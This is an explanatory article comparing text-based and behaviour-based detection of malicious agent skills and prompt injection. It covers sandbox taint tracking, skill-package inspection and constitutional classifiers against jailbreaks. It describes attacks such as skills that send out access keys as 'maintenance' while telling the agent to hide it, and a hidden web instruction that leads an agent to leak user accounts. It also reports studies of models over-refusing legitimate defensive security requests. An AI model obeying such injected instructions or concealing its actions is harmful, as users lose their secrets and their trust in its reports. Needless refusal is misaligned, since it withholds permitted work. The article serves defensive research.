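# Detecting harmful actions by AI agents: judging text or watching behaviour

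## What the two kinds of detector look at

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, operates other software on a person's behalf. It can open files, run commands and send data over a network, which makes it useful for programming and office work. But anyone who can influence the instructions an agent follows can also do damage with the user's own tools. Detecting or preventing that damage is a young problem in computer security, and specialists disagree about where to look. Some inspect the text that an agent reads and writes, while others record what it does on the computer. There is also a case for comparing its actions with what the user authorised.

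Antivirus software was developed to detect malicious code, and a harmful instruction in plain English contains none. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) explains that the operating system never executes such an instruction, which takes effect only because the agent follows it.

### How an agent acts

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a language model that reasons, tools that act on the computer, and a control loop that passes material between the two. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop in Codex, the company's programming agent. The program puts the user's request into a prompt, the text the model receives, and the model generates a response. That response may be a tool call, which is a structured request to read a file, run a command or send a message. The loop carries out the request and returns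 the result to the model, which may then make another. This can repeat many times in one turn, which ends when the model writes a message to the user. OpenAI points out that this message may be the lesser part of the output, because the tool calls have already changed files on the machine. The full ordered record of these actions is the agent's trajectory.

Agents' tools are few and general. *The Era of Semantic Security* (Hand, 2025) lists reading files, writing files, executing commands and using a browser as typical. Hand observes that a coding assistant and a personal assistant that goes through someone's email use the same tools and differ only in their standing instructions.

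Users can extend an agent with skills, which Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes as folders of instructions, scripts and other resources that the agent loads when it needs them. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model starts with only each skill's name, location and short description, and opens the full instructions when a task seems to call for them. Most skills come from third parties through online marketplaces, and users rarely read them closely. Yet the agent that follows a skill's instructions may have access to private files, company code, email and passwords.

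### A backup skill

A skill named "project backup" might tell an agent to collect a project's configuration files after every change, pack them into an archive and send it to a server. Configuration files often contain passwords and access keys. The skill is useful if the server belongs to the user's employer and the user wanted copies kept off the machine, but the same steps are theft if the server belongs to a stranger who published the skill to collect other people's keys.

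Schmotz and colleagues included a similar case in their benchmark, a standard set of tests for agents. They added a line to a skill for making presentations, telling the agent to send a copy of each changed document to "our central server". They then varied the security policy in the agent's standing instructions. Sending the file is correct under a policy that approves backups to the server, but it is a security failure under one that forbids transfers to unapproved destinations. They regard the case as ambiguous when there is no policy, and they warn against penalising the agent too heavily for complying. The benchmark has 41 such context-dependent instructions and 30 that no agent should ever carry out. The researchers chose that mixture, so it doesn't indicate how common each kind is in a marketplace.

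In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a presentation skill they found while analysing real-world skills. One of its editing steps requires the agent to run a backup script, which uploads the finished file to a fixed third-party server. The written step looks like routine housekeeping, and the script is a short upload program whose potential harm depends on what the file contains. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that a detector has to examine the instructions and the code together. They reject flagging every script that sends data outside, because legitimate skills do this too.

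In *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) report finding a more openly hostile skill file, which directed an agent to send out access keys and configuration files as "maintenance". It had gone nearly two months without a detection on VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files. Both work for Google and are presenting its text-analysis product, so the example favours their case.

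### The layers of evidence

An agent reads the user's request, the operator's standing instructions, its skill files, and any web pages, emails and documents it opens. These have different authors, and anyone who can write to one of them can put a falsehood there. According to Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), this matters so much for language models because they process commands, emails and retrieved documents as one sequence, with no built-in boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

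Skills make the layer even harder to police. Many defences look for instructions where only data should be, but Schmotz and colleagues point out that a skill file consists entirely of instructions. The defender has to decide whether one of them is bad. Having the exact text is not enough to decide this, because the phrase "our central server" is only the skill author's claim about who owns the server.

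**Reasoning text** is the working that many models write out before they answer or act. Only the model writes it, but everything the model has read can influence it. Reasoning text is valuable because it may state the purpose of an action, for instance that the agent is packing the configuration files because the skill requires a backup. If the skill's explanation is false and the model has accepted it, the reasoning will repeat the falsehood without the model intending to deceive. The reasoning may also differ from the process that actually produced the action.

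**Messages written.** The model also writes to the user, to other agents and to people outside. OpenAI gives the example of a closing message telling the user that the agent has added the file they asked for. In such a message, the model is reporting on its own work. Whoever controls the model's instructions can also distort the report. For example, the skill that Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found included an instruction not to mention the transfer.

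The model writes each tool call, and the control loop executes it and can log it. An intact log is good evidence of what the agent asked for, but weaker evidence of what happened next. If the agent runs a backup script, for example, the call records the script's name, but the script's author chose which files it copies and where they go. Zheng and colleagues criticise monitoring inside the agent's own software because a single shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can start activity that the monitor does not see. Such monitoring also depends on the agent's software reporting accurately.

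**Operating-system effects.** Software has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A recorder there captures these events whichever program caused them, including programs that the agent's script started. Neither the model nor a skill's author can change the record by choosing different words. Zheng and colleagues call the kernel boundary tamper-proof, which is accurate only as long as nobody gains control of the kernel or the recorder.

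A kernel record does not include the reason for an event. Hand compares an agent that searches a downloads folder for a draft with one that reads the same folder to steal business documents. Both use the same system functions on the same files. Hand's employer sells endpoint security, software that protects individual computers, so it has an interest in showing that older tools fall short. But Zheng and colleagues make the same point about an agent writing a script.

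Evidence collected closer to the operating system is thus harder to forge, but also harder to interpret. In the backup example, the kernel can record the address the archive was sent to, but that record doesn't show who owns the server or whether the user agreed to the transfer. Those facts have to come from elsewhere, such as a company policy or the user.

### Where the two kinds of detection meet

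Content-based detection identifies harm from what a text says, whether the text is an instruction, a message, a document or the model's reasoning. Behaviour-based detection identifies harm from recorded actions and their effects, such as tool calls, files read, programs started and data sent. A static scan inspects a skill's text and code without running it. A sandbox run executes the skill in an isolated environment and records what it does, so it is a behaviour-based method.

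Tool calls are hard to assign to either kind of detector, because a tool call is both an action and text that a model wrote. A detector can search a command for suspicious wording or check which files the command opened.

Zhao and colleagues' scanner also mixes the two methods, using only a skill's text to work out what the skill would do if run. A language model translates each written step into a small vocabulary of operations. For example, an instruction to read a key file and upload it becomes a file-read followed by a network-send, with the output of the first as the input of the second. The scanner joins these operations to a map of the bundled scripts, then applies fixed rules to trace where sensitive data goes in the combined map.

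AgentSight, the monitoring system that Zheng and colleagues built, crosses the line from the other side. It records kernel events, but it also captures the text passing between the agent and its model, and it uses three clues to connect them:

- which program started which;
- whether an event came within a fraction of a second of a model response;
- whether a file name or web address in the response reappears in the event.

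A second language model then judges the combined record. In one test, an agent building a software project followed a hidden instruction on a web page and sent the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 recorded events into 37, and the second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. This was a single staged attack, and the paper does not report how many harmless sessions the same model would have flagged as attacks.

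A language model can therefore be the judge in either kind of detection. The useful difference is in the evidence, which is either words that somebody chose or a record of events.

### Two meanings of "semantic"

The word "semantic" has changed meaning in this field. In 2005, *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection*, by Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, used it to refer to what a program does. Scanners at the time compared code with stored patterns, and malware authors evaded them by altering the code while keeping its effect. The remedy was to look at behaviour, because disguising a program changes its syntax but must preserve its intended behaviour, as *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (2008) states.

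Christodorescu and colleagues described malicious behaviour with templates, short sequences of instructions with blanks for the particulars. One template takes data from one region of memory, transforms it, writes the result to another region and then jumps there to run it. Some worms unpacked their hidden code this way. A program contains the behaviour if there is some way of filling the blanks, and some starting state with identical memory, from which the program and the template run to matching results. The first requirement is

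$$\text{mem}(s^T_k)[a] = \text{mem}(s_r)[a]$$

for every memory address $a$ that the template changes, where $s^T_k$ is the template's final state and $s_r$ the program's. In words, both must leave the same values in those places. The template's requests to the operating system must also occur, in the same order, among the program's own. Finally, if the template ends by jumping into memory it has altered, the program must do so too. With a single template the researchers' tool detected several variants of Netsky and Beagle, two worms active in 2004. It did so by analysing the code without running it, so even this older "semantic" detection was not behavioural monitoring in the strict sense.

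In 2026 the word usually refers to the meaning of natural language. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra write that the risk now lies in "the semantics of intent" as well as in the syntax of code. Semantic malware, in this newer sense, is a set of natural-language instructions that make an agent do harm with its own tools, without malicious code. Turner (2026), in *Brainworm*, treats "promptware" as a synonym. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), who proposed that term, define it more broadly in *The Promptware Kill Chain* as malware that starts with a prompt and exploits an application's language model. The prompt may be text, an image or audio. A prompt that leads an agent to run malicious code would count as promptware but not as semantic malware as defined here. Brodt and colleagues exclude conventional software exploits, such as those that corrupt a program's memory, even when the outcome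 is the same.

The change of meaning makes the older research easy to misapply. The 2005 result supports examining what code does, not just how it is written, but it isn't evidence that a detector can recognise a harmful instruction by reading prose.

### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose that a marketplace holds 1,000 backup skills and that 20 of them send the user's files to a thief. A detector examines them all, with these invented results:

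| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 18 of 67, or about 27%, so nearly three in four alarms are false.

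Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If half the skills were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 95%. Zhao and colleagues tested their scanner on 117 malicious and 117 benign skills.

The two kinds of error also affect the user differently. According to *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, when a monitor checks skills before an agent loads them, a false positive blocks a legitimate skill and frustrates the user, while a missed case exposes the agent to attack. Counting either error requires someone to have already sorted the skills correctly into harmful and harmless. To classify a backup skill, that person would need to know who owns the server and what the user had agreed to.

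## The case for watching what agents do

Someone who publishes a backup skill that steals access keys can describe the upload as a backup, as maintenance or as a compliance check, and can rewrite the description whenever a scanner catches it. Whatever the description, some program on the victim's computer must open the files that contain the keys, and some program must send them out. Supporters of behaviour-based detection start from the fact that the thief can easily change the wording but cannot avoid these two steps.

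### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A skill's author can reword harmful instructions without limit and at almost no cost.
2. A given harm requires certain effects on the computer, whatever the wording.
3. A layer that the author did not write, such as the operating system's kernel, can record those effects.
4. Therefore, a detector that relies on the effects will still work after the wording changes.

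*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the effects that different harms require. Stealing credentials involves reading sensitive data and sending it to an outside address. A skill that plants malicious software has to create or run a program, and a destructive skill has to write outside the area it is allowed to change. An attacker can choose which program opens a file of passwords, but cannot steal the contents unless some program opens it.

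This reasoning shows that the detector is robust to rewording, but not that it is accurate. A detector that flagged every program that opened a file would be unaffected by rewording, but it would be useless. To be useful in practice, a detector must record the channel through which the harm passes, or it will miss the harm. Harmless agents must also behave differently from harmful ones, or the detector will flag both.

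Satisfying both assumptions at once is hard. Few attackers could steal private data without matching the description "something read a private file and something used the network", but a lot of ordinary programming work matches it too. A narrower description would match fewer harmless agents but would be easier for an attacker to avoid.

### Origins in intrusion detection

The argument for watching behaviour is much older than AI agents. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) began from the hypothesis that people who exploit a computer's weaknesses will use it abnormally, so a monitor can detect break-ins from records of use. Her model compared each user's activity with a statistical profile of that user's normal behaviour, so the defender did not need to know the attack in advance.

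Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, applied the idea to programs instead of users. They reasoned that code stored on a disk is unlikely to do damage until it runs, and that running programs do damage through system calls, the requests by which a program asks the kernel to open a file or start another program. They recorded a program during normal work and noted, for each call, which calls came one place later, two places later and so on up to $k$ places. These pairs made up a database of normal behaviour. In a new recording, any pair missing from the database counted as a mismatch. For a recording of $L$ calls, the largest possible number of mismatches is

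$$k\left(L - \frac{k+1}{2}\right).$$

In the worked example, with $L = 8$ and $k = 3$, changing one call produces 4 of 18 possible mismatches, or 22%.

Their main test was on sendmail, a Unix program that delivers email. The program's behaviour was very regular. Although 112 test messages generated over 1.5 million system calls, the database needed only about 1,500 entries. Successful attacks on sendmail and on a printing program had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 5.3% with the longest window the researchers tried. A configuration mistake that made two accounts forward mail to each other endlessly had a rate of 2.3%, higher than some of the attacks. Abnormal behaviour therefore indicated that something was wrong, but it didn't reliably separate attacks from faults.

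Forrest and colleagues stated that their method depended on a program's calls being regular in normal use and on an attack producing some unusual sequence of calls. They expected normal use to be regular because most programs' code is fixed. They expected to miss an intruder using another person's account.

An agent that follows a malicious skill fits these conditions poorly. Its model composes new commands for each task, so there is less of a fixed pattern to learn. The skill also doesn't have to exploit a hole in any program, because it can use access the user has already given the agent, like the intruder with someone else's account. The skill detectors described below still record system calls or tool calls, but they look for particular harmful effects instead of departures from a learned routine.

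Christodorescu and colleagues had tried to recognise what code does without running it. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007), Moser, Kruegel and Kirda showed that malware authors could also defeat detectors of this kind. They concluded that dynamic analysis, which means running a program and observing it, is "a necessary complement to static detection techniques" because it monitors the instructions a program actually executes. They studied compiled programs, so applying their conclusion to written instructions is an analogy. It seems a fair one, since an agent will follow the same request in many different phrasings.

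Researchers have since run large numbers of add-ons from online marketplaces to see what they do. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of 48,332 browser extensions in 2014 and 30,801 voice-assistant skills in 2020. It also cites a study by Liu and colleagues, who collected 98,380 agent skills, picked out 4,287 suspicious ones with static analysis, and ran those with fake credentials while tracing their system calls. They confirmed 157 malicious skills. The collection could contain more, because any that static analysis missed were never run.

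### How a sandbox detector follows a secret

A skill does nothing until an agent has a task that calls for it, so the tester first has to choose which of the skill's behaviours to test. In *Runtime Skill Audit*, Lan and Xiao (2026) have a language model read the skill and list the tools the skill might use, such as file access, shell commands, the web or the agent's stored memory. The model then writes a plausible user request meant to make the agent use the riskier ones. For the backup skill described earlier, the request might be to change a setting in a small software project, since the skill tells the agent to make a copy after every change.

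The sandbox must also contain data worth stealing. Lan and Xiao plant mock credentials and files, and they imitate services that the sandbox lacks, such as a command for using Gmail. SkillDetonate, the detector that Ji and colleagues built, supplies fake secrets when a file is read. If a program opens a file listed as sensitive, a layer between the program and the disk returns a unique marker instead of the file's contents. In the backup example, the agent's archiving program opens the project's settings file and receives a marker instead of the database password.

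As the task runs, SkillDetonate records the system calls for reading files, writing files and starting programs, and monitors network connections. For the backup skill, the log would show an archiving program reading the settings file and writing an archive, then an upload program reading the archive and connecting to an outside address.

**Taint analysis** marks data from a sensitive source and follows the mark wherever the data goes. In SkillDetonate, a program that reads a marked file passes the mark to every file it writes afterwards. The archive therefore becomes marked, and so does whatever the upload program sends after reading it. Compressing or encrypting the archive makes no difference, because the rule follows the connections between programs and files and doesn't look for the original text. The rule is coarse because it also marks unrelated files that a program writes after reading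 a secret.

The agent could also read the settings file itself and copy the password into a message, which is harder to capture in a log of files and programs. The model has only ever received the marker, so if the marker appears in the model's output, the detector can trace it to the sensitive file. If the skill produces new instruction files during the run, SkillDetonate also feeds them back to the agent and observes what happens.

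Finally, the detector applies two rules. The confidentiality rule forbids marked data from reaching any outside address that is not on an approved list. The integrity rule limits where the skill may write and forbids it from installing or running programs from untrusted sources. The backup skill breaks the confidentiality rule if its server is not on the list.

The result depends on lists of approved servers and sensitive files that somebody has to write. If the user's employer owns a server but nobody has added it to the approved list, the detector will flag a harmless backup to it. The presentation skill that Zhao and colleagues found uploads a finished slide deck, and SkillDetonate would not mark that file unless someone had classed presentations as sensitive. In 2008, Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar argued in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment*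 that taint tracking, the technique SkillDetonate uses, is robust against attacks on benign software but meets several difficulties when the software is untrusted, as a stranger's skill is.

An effect during a run may also have nothing to do with the skill. An agent asked to save a project might archive its settings file even without the skill. To exclude such effects, *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) runs the same task from the same starting state with and without the skill, then discards the effects that occur in both. It repeats the pair of runs with a decoy file added to give hidden behaviour a chance to appear. An effect that remains counts as a violation only if the action was completed, something in the skill's files explains it, and the advertised task doesn't require it.

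This comparison establishes cause better than a single run does. However, Li and colleagues determine what the task requires partly from the skill's own description. A skill that advertises storing copies on a remote server must upload them to do its job, so the test could classify the upload as acceptable even when an attacker owns the server.

### Detection rates and test sets

Lan and Xiao tested their method on 100 skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent. It flagged 44 of 50 malicious skills and 4 of 50 harmless ones, which gives 88% recall, an 8% false positive rate and 90% accuracy (the share of verdicts that were right). They report 77% accuracy for the best static scanner. But the 70% recall and 12% false positive rate they list for it imply 79% accuracy on this test set, which would make the gap 11 points rather than 13.

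The malicious half of the skills came from two existing benchmarks, one of them Skill-Inject by Schmotz and colleagues. This half included 12 skills that sent credentials or other data over the network, 8 that abused software installation, 6 that misused payments or accounts, and 5 that abused email or messaging. The harmless half came from OpenClaw's public marketplace.

The malicious and harmless skills in the test have different purposes. Lan and Xiao class 31 of the malicious skills as network, payment or email skills, but none of the harmless ones, which they sort into general assistance, memory, files and system tasks. Some of the general-assistance skills may use the network, but the test apparently had few harmless skills whose main job is to send out data or money, the kind a behavioural detector is most likely to confuse with theft. The sample is also small, so four false alarms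 among 50 harmless skills are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

Ji and colleagues used larger sets. Their synthetic test included 150 malicious and 50 harmless skills, each in three forms that looked different but behaved the same. The detector, SkillDetonate, flagged 96.7% of the malicious versions and 2% of the harmless ones (3 of 150 runs). They excluded social engineering attacks, which manipulate people, as beyond the detector's scope.

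They also tested SkillDetonate on real malicious skills. From a collection of 703, they kept the 622 whose harmful effect they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. SkillDetonate detected 87.3% of these on average across the three forms. The test included no harmless skills, so it could not measure a false positive rate.

| Test | Malicious skills | Harmless skills | Recall | False positive rate |
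|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and Xiao | 50 | 50 | 88% | 8% |
| Ji and colleagues, synthetic | 150, in three forms | 50, in three forms | 96.7% | 2% |
| Ji and colleagues, real | 622, in three forms | none | 87.3% | not measured |

Ji and colleagues also tested SkillDetonate without taint analysis. Recall on the synthetic set fell only from 96.7% to 95.8%, but the false positive rate rose from 2% to 16%. Without the marks, the detector could not distinguish a skill that merely opened a sensitive file or used the network from one that sent the file's contents away. This is good evidence that following data can make harmful and harmless behaviour easier to separate, at least for theft. Even with taint analysis, about half of SkillDetonate's alarms would be false if 2% of skills were harmful, as in the earlier marketplace example.

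Li and colleagues, a separate team, report similar figures for SkillSentry. On two benchmarks that mix harmful and harmless skills, its recall was 96.1% and 94.7%, with false positive rates of 4.15% and 2.33%. On the second benchmark, a scanner that only had a language model read each skill's files caught more of the harmful skills (98.7%), but with a higher false positive rate (3.9%). Running a skill is therefore not always more accurate than reading its files when nobody has tried to disguise the skill.

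The same pattern appears in SkillDetonate's test on real skills. A static scanner from Cisco flagged 98.6% of the skills in their original form, while SkillDetonate flagged 87.6%. Watching behaviour had the advantage only after an attacker changed the text, as expected from the robustness argument.

### When the appearance changes

In the studies by Lan and Xiao and by Ji and colleagues, static detection became far less reliable when a skill's appearance changed but its behaviour did not. The behavioural detectors were affected much less. Lan and Xiao revised 20 malicious skills over several rounds, and their method caught 19 or 20 of them in every round. SkillDetonate's recall on real malicious skills stayed between 83.8% and 90.5% across the three forms.

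Both results strongly support the claim about rewording, but neither shows how well the detectors would work against someone specifically trying to evade them. Lan and Xiao chose each round's revisions by their effect on static scanners, so the process did not favour behaviour that their own method would miss. Ji and colleagues designed both the changes in appearance and the detector, but they also tested skills altered with a method from other researchers, and SkillDetonate flagged 89.3% of those.

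SkillSentry also kept most of its recall on altered skills, between 76% and 100% depending on the kind of alteration, but its false positive rate rose to 18% in one of those tests.

The two main studies also use "behaviour" in different senses. SkillDetonate applies fixed rules to system events, without using a model to judge them. In *Runtime Skill Audit*, a language model judges the trace, which includes the agent's actions, its messages and the contents of files it opened.

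In one of Lan and Xiao's cases, a skill for tidying reports contained a script that would have sent the agent's login file to an outside server. The agent read the script, recognised the danger and refused to run it, so no data left the sandbox. The method still correctly labelled the skill harmful, but its evidence was the text of the script, which was in the trace because the agent had read it. Some of the method's success may therefore come from a model reading a skill's contents with more context. Knowledge of earlier attacks also contributed. When Lan and Xiao removed the stored attack patterns and lessons from previous runs, recall fell to 82% and the false positive rate doubled to 16%.

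### Harm that does not happen during the test

SkillDetonate would not have flagged the tidying skill, because the detector's rules apply only to what happens. In most of its misses on real malicious skills, the agent read the harmful instruction but did not carry it out. A more cautious test agent can therefore make the detector miss a skill that might succeed with a user's more obedient agent. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent specifically to follow every instruction a skill gives. SkillDetonate missed other skills because they depended on a server or account that no longer existed or that the sandbox did not provide, and a few runs exceeded the 900-second limit.

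A run without suspicious behaviour is thus much weaker evidence that a skill is safe than an alarm is that it is harmful. Zhao and colleagues do not treat a failure to reproduce suspicious behaviour as a sign that a skill is benign, and SkillSentry returns "unresolved" when it cannot complete a required test. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) also warn against clearing a skill after one uneventful run, even though adding runtime evidence to a skill's text raised their combined score for precision and recall from 0.70 to 0.85.

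More runs would cover more situations but take more time. SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for Cisco's static scanner. Testing a marketplace of 40,000 skills once would take about 1,700 hours of machine time. That is feasible if many machines share the work, but testing each skill on more tasks would multiply the total.

If a monitor runs during the agent's real work, nobody has to guess which task will trigger the harm. If a skill steals something, the monitor records the skill reading and sending it. But the monitor has to stop the transfer before it finishes, and it cannot replace every password with a marker, because legitimate tasks need the real passwords.

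## The case for judging what the text means

A monitor that catches the backup skill's upload in time must still decide whether to stop it, and stopping every upload would also break legitimate backups. Supporters of content-based detection prefer to read the skill before the agent loads it and work out what the upload is for. They argue that actions do not reveal their purpose, that text is available before any damage occurs, and that some harms consist of text alone.

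### Purpose is not in the action

The argument rests on cases like Hand's two agents in the downloads folder, whose actions look identical at the operating-system level. Hand adds that agents' normal behaviour makes suspicious patterns hard to define. An agent asked five times to "analyze the financial data" may follow five different plans. It may also try five ways to open a file before a sixth works, leaving a record similar to that of an intruder testing what they can access.

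Hand cites PowerShell, a scripting tool that comes with Windows, as a precedent. Administrators use it to manage computers, and attackers adopted it because it was powerful and already installed. Defenders responded with AMSI, an interface for inspecting PowerShell commands before they run, which stopped the most obvious attacks. But administrators and intruders use the same query to look up accounts on a company network, and AMSI could not determine why someone was running it. Security teams came to treat all use of PowerShell as suspicious and made exceptions case by case. Hand thinks this was acceptable because PowerShell had a limited use. Agents already handle invoices and social media posts, so the same policy would require far more exceptions.

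The downloads-folder example covers only reading files. A thief also has to send the documents somewhere, unlike someone looking for a draft, and a monitor can record that difference. The backup skill is a better example because the honest and dishonest versions both read, pack and upload the same files. Hand's argument is therefore strong when every step of a harmful action also occurs in legitimate work, and weaker otherwise.

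Even where the argument holds, the text may not reveal the purpose. Hand compares prompt filters and safety classifiers to AMSI and says attackers are already getting past them. He wants defenders to ask whether the user requested the access, whether it fits the user's role and usual activity, whether the timing makes sense, and what happens to the data afterwards. Defenders can hardly answer the first three questions from a skill's text, because its author usually knows nothing about the user.

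### Text comes early, and is sometimes all there is

A detector that reads a skill's instructions can block the skill before an agent follows them. This matters when the harm can't be undone, as when an agent sends a password to a stranger. Reading also covers instructions that a test run never triggers or that the test agent doesn't follow, as happened in most of SkillDetonate's misses on real skills.

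This advantage disappears when an agent opens a web page or an email in the middle of its work, because an inspection at installation cannot cover text that may not have been written yet.

In other cases there is no action to watch. If a chatbot tells someone how to make a chemical weapon, the harm lies in the explanation. The log contains a conversation and no tool calls, so a detector has to judge the words.

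### Kinds of content detector

The simplest content detector is a list of forbidden words or phrases. It is fast, gives the same answer every time and shows exactly which words caused an alarm. But it only checks whether those words appear. A rule against "upload the password file" would also flag a skill that tells the agent never to upload the password file, and it would miss the same instruction worded differently.

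A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, scores new text, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. The score measures how closely the text resembles the examples, so the classifier can recognise a request even after someone has rephrased or translated it. But resemblance is a poor guide to harm where attackers and defenders discuss the same things.

Chatbot refusals, which also come from training, show the problem. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 requests that students had written while defending computer systems in a competition. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. When the researchers tried to predict the refusals from attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation together, their predictions scored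 0.572, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from a numerical summary of each request's meaning scored 0.827. The models apparently reacted to how close a request was to harmful subject matter, and a student's question about how an intruder keeps access to a machine is very close.

Developers can also ask a language model what a text is meant to achieve. The model can compare passages, for instance a skill's description with its instructions, and give reasons for its verdict. To see whether stating the purpose improves the verdict, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people write down what the user wanted in each of 1,275 difficult prompts and label the prompt safe or harmful. They then trained a small model to produce both. They scored it by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one figure:

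$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Across five public tests, the model averaged 0.836 when training rewarded a faithful statement of purpose as well as a correct label, and 0.818 when it rewarded only the label and the format. Rewarding a faithful statement therefore helped slightly. GPT-5.4, a much larger general model from OpenAI, scored 0.815 without special training. In several false alarms, an earlier version of the model correctly described a prompt's harmless purpose but still labelled the prompt harmful.

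The people who labelled the prompts agreed only moderately about which were harmful, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of a model's apparent errors on prompts as hard as these may be matters of opinion.

None of these detectors can represent a fact that is absent from the text. A language model can answer that the backup skill's upload is for safekeeping, which is true of the honest version but not of the thief's.

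### Microsoft's inspection of skill packages

*Intent‑Aware Static Inspection for Agent and Skill Packages* (nirwandogra, 2026), a post by a Microsoft employee, treats a package's instructions as a short specification of behaviour. The inspection extracts the readable text, including descriptions, instructions and examples, and summarises in plain language what the package should do. It then checks for risky actions, such as broad access to data or requests for credentials. Thresholds determine how closely to review each package, and the reviewer keeps the summary and the reasons for the decision. The post mentions the cost of running a model, so a language model evidently does at least some of the reading.

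The post lists six warning signals:

- instructions that go further than a narrow description of the package;
- sweeping defaults, such as "for every user";
- sending output to outside addresses that don't fit the stated purpose;
- asking users for passwords or other secrets;
- concealment, such as "don't mention this to the user";
- treating untrusted text as commands.

The "maintenance" skill that Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found would match at least two of these, since it sent out access keys and told the agent not to mention it. The thief's backup skill is harder to detect because its instructions put copies on a server, just as its description says. The inspection mostly compares one thing the author wrote with another, so it works when the author has been careless or has something to hide from the user, but not when everything in the package is consistent with the same false story.

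nirwandogra reports that Microsoft reviewed about 400 packages in a month with one false positive, and that most took less than ten seconds. That is much faster than a SkillDetonate run. The post gives the false positive rate as less than 0.0001%, but one in 400 is 0.25%, and a sample of that size is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.4%. That is still low. The post gives no figure for harmful packages that the inspection missed, and a detector that flagged almost nothing would also produce very few false positives.

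### Turning written rules into a classifier

The best evidence that a machine can judge meaning reliably comes from a much narrower problem. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its chatbot, Claude, from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject.

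The system starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden kinds include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted kinds include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines. A language model without refusal training then writes questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers. Each example comes from a known category, so nobody has to label thousands of texts by hand.

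Other software translates and rephrases the examples without changing their meaning, so that the classifier learns to ignore the wording. The researchers also add disguised requests, and harmless material to reduce false alarms. When a new danger appears, they can change the written rules and generate new examples.

They use the examples to train two classifiers, one of which reads the user's message. The other reads Claude's answer as it appears and estimates after every token (a word or part of one) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the answer stops there.

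In the first large test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to defeat a prototype. None of their reports contained sufficiently detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype would have been unusable in practice, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website.

The researchers then expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and trained smaller models. The new version blocked over 95% of automated attempts to extract chemical-weapons information, compared with 14% for Claude's built-in training alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 conversations, and used 23.7% more computing power. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably for chemistry questions. Most people never ask Claude about anything close to chemical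 weapons, so the average understates the effect on those who do.

They also compared the trained classifiers with a larger general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received only written instructions, sometimes with 32 examples. In this narrow subject, the trained classifiers blocked more attempts, refused fewer ordinary conversations and cost less to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now old, so the results might be different today.

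### The second version

An answer can look harmless on its own but harmful when read with the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that judges the question and answer together. This made the system harder to defeat but required 50% more compute, so they looked for a less compute-intensive way to screen the traffic first.

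While it writes, Claude computes large sets of numbers called activations, which represent the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$p = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the set of activations after token $t$, $W$ the weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ a function that converts any number into a probability. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determined the outcome in those cases.

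The table shows the design at four stages. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the test questions.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Share of traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
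| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

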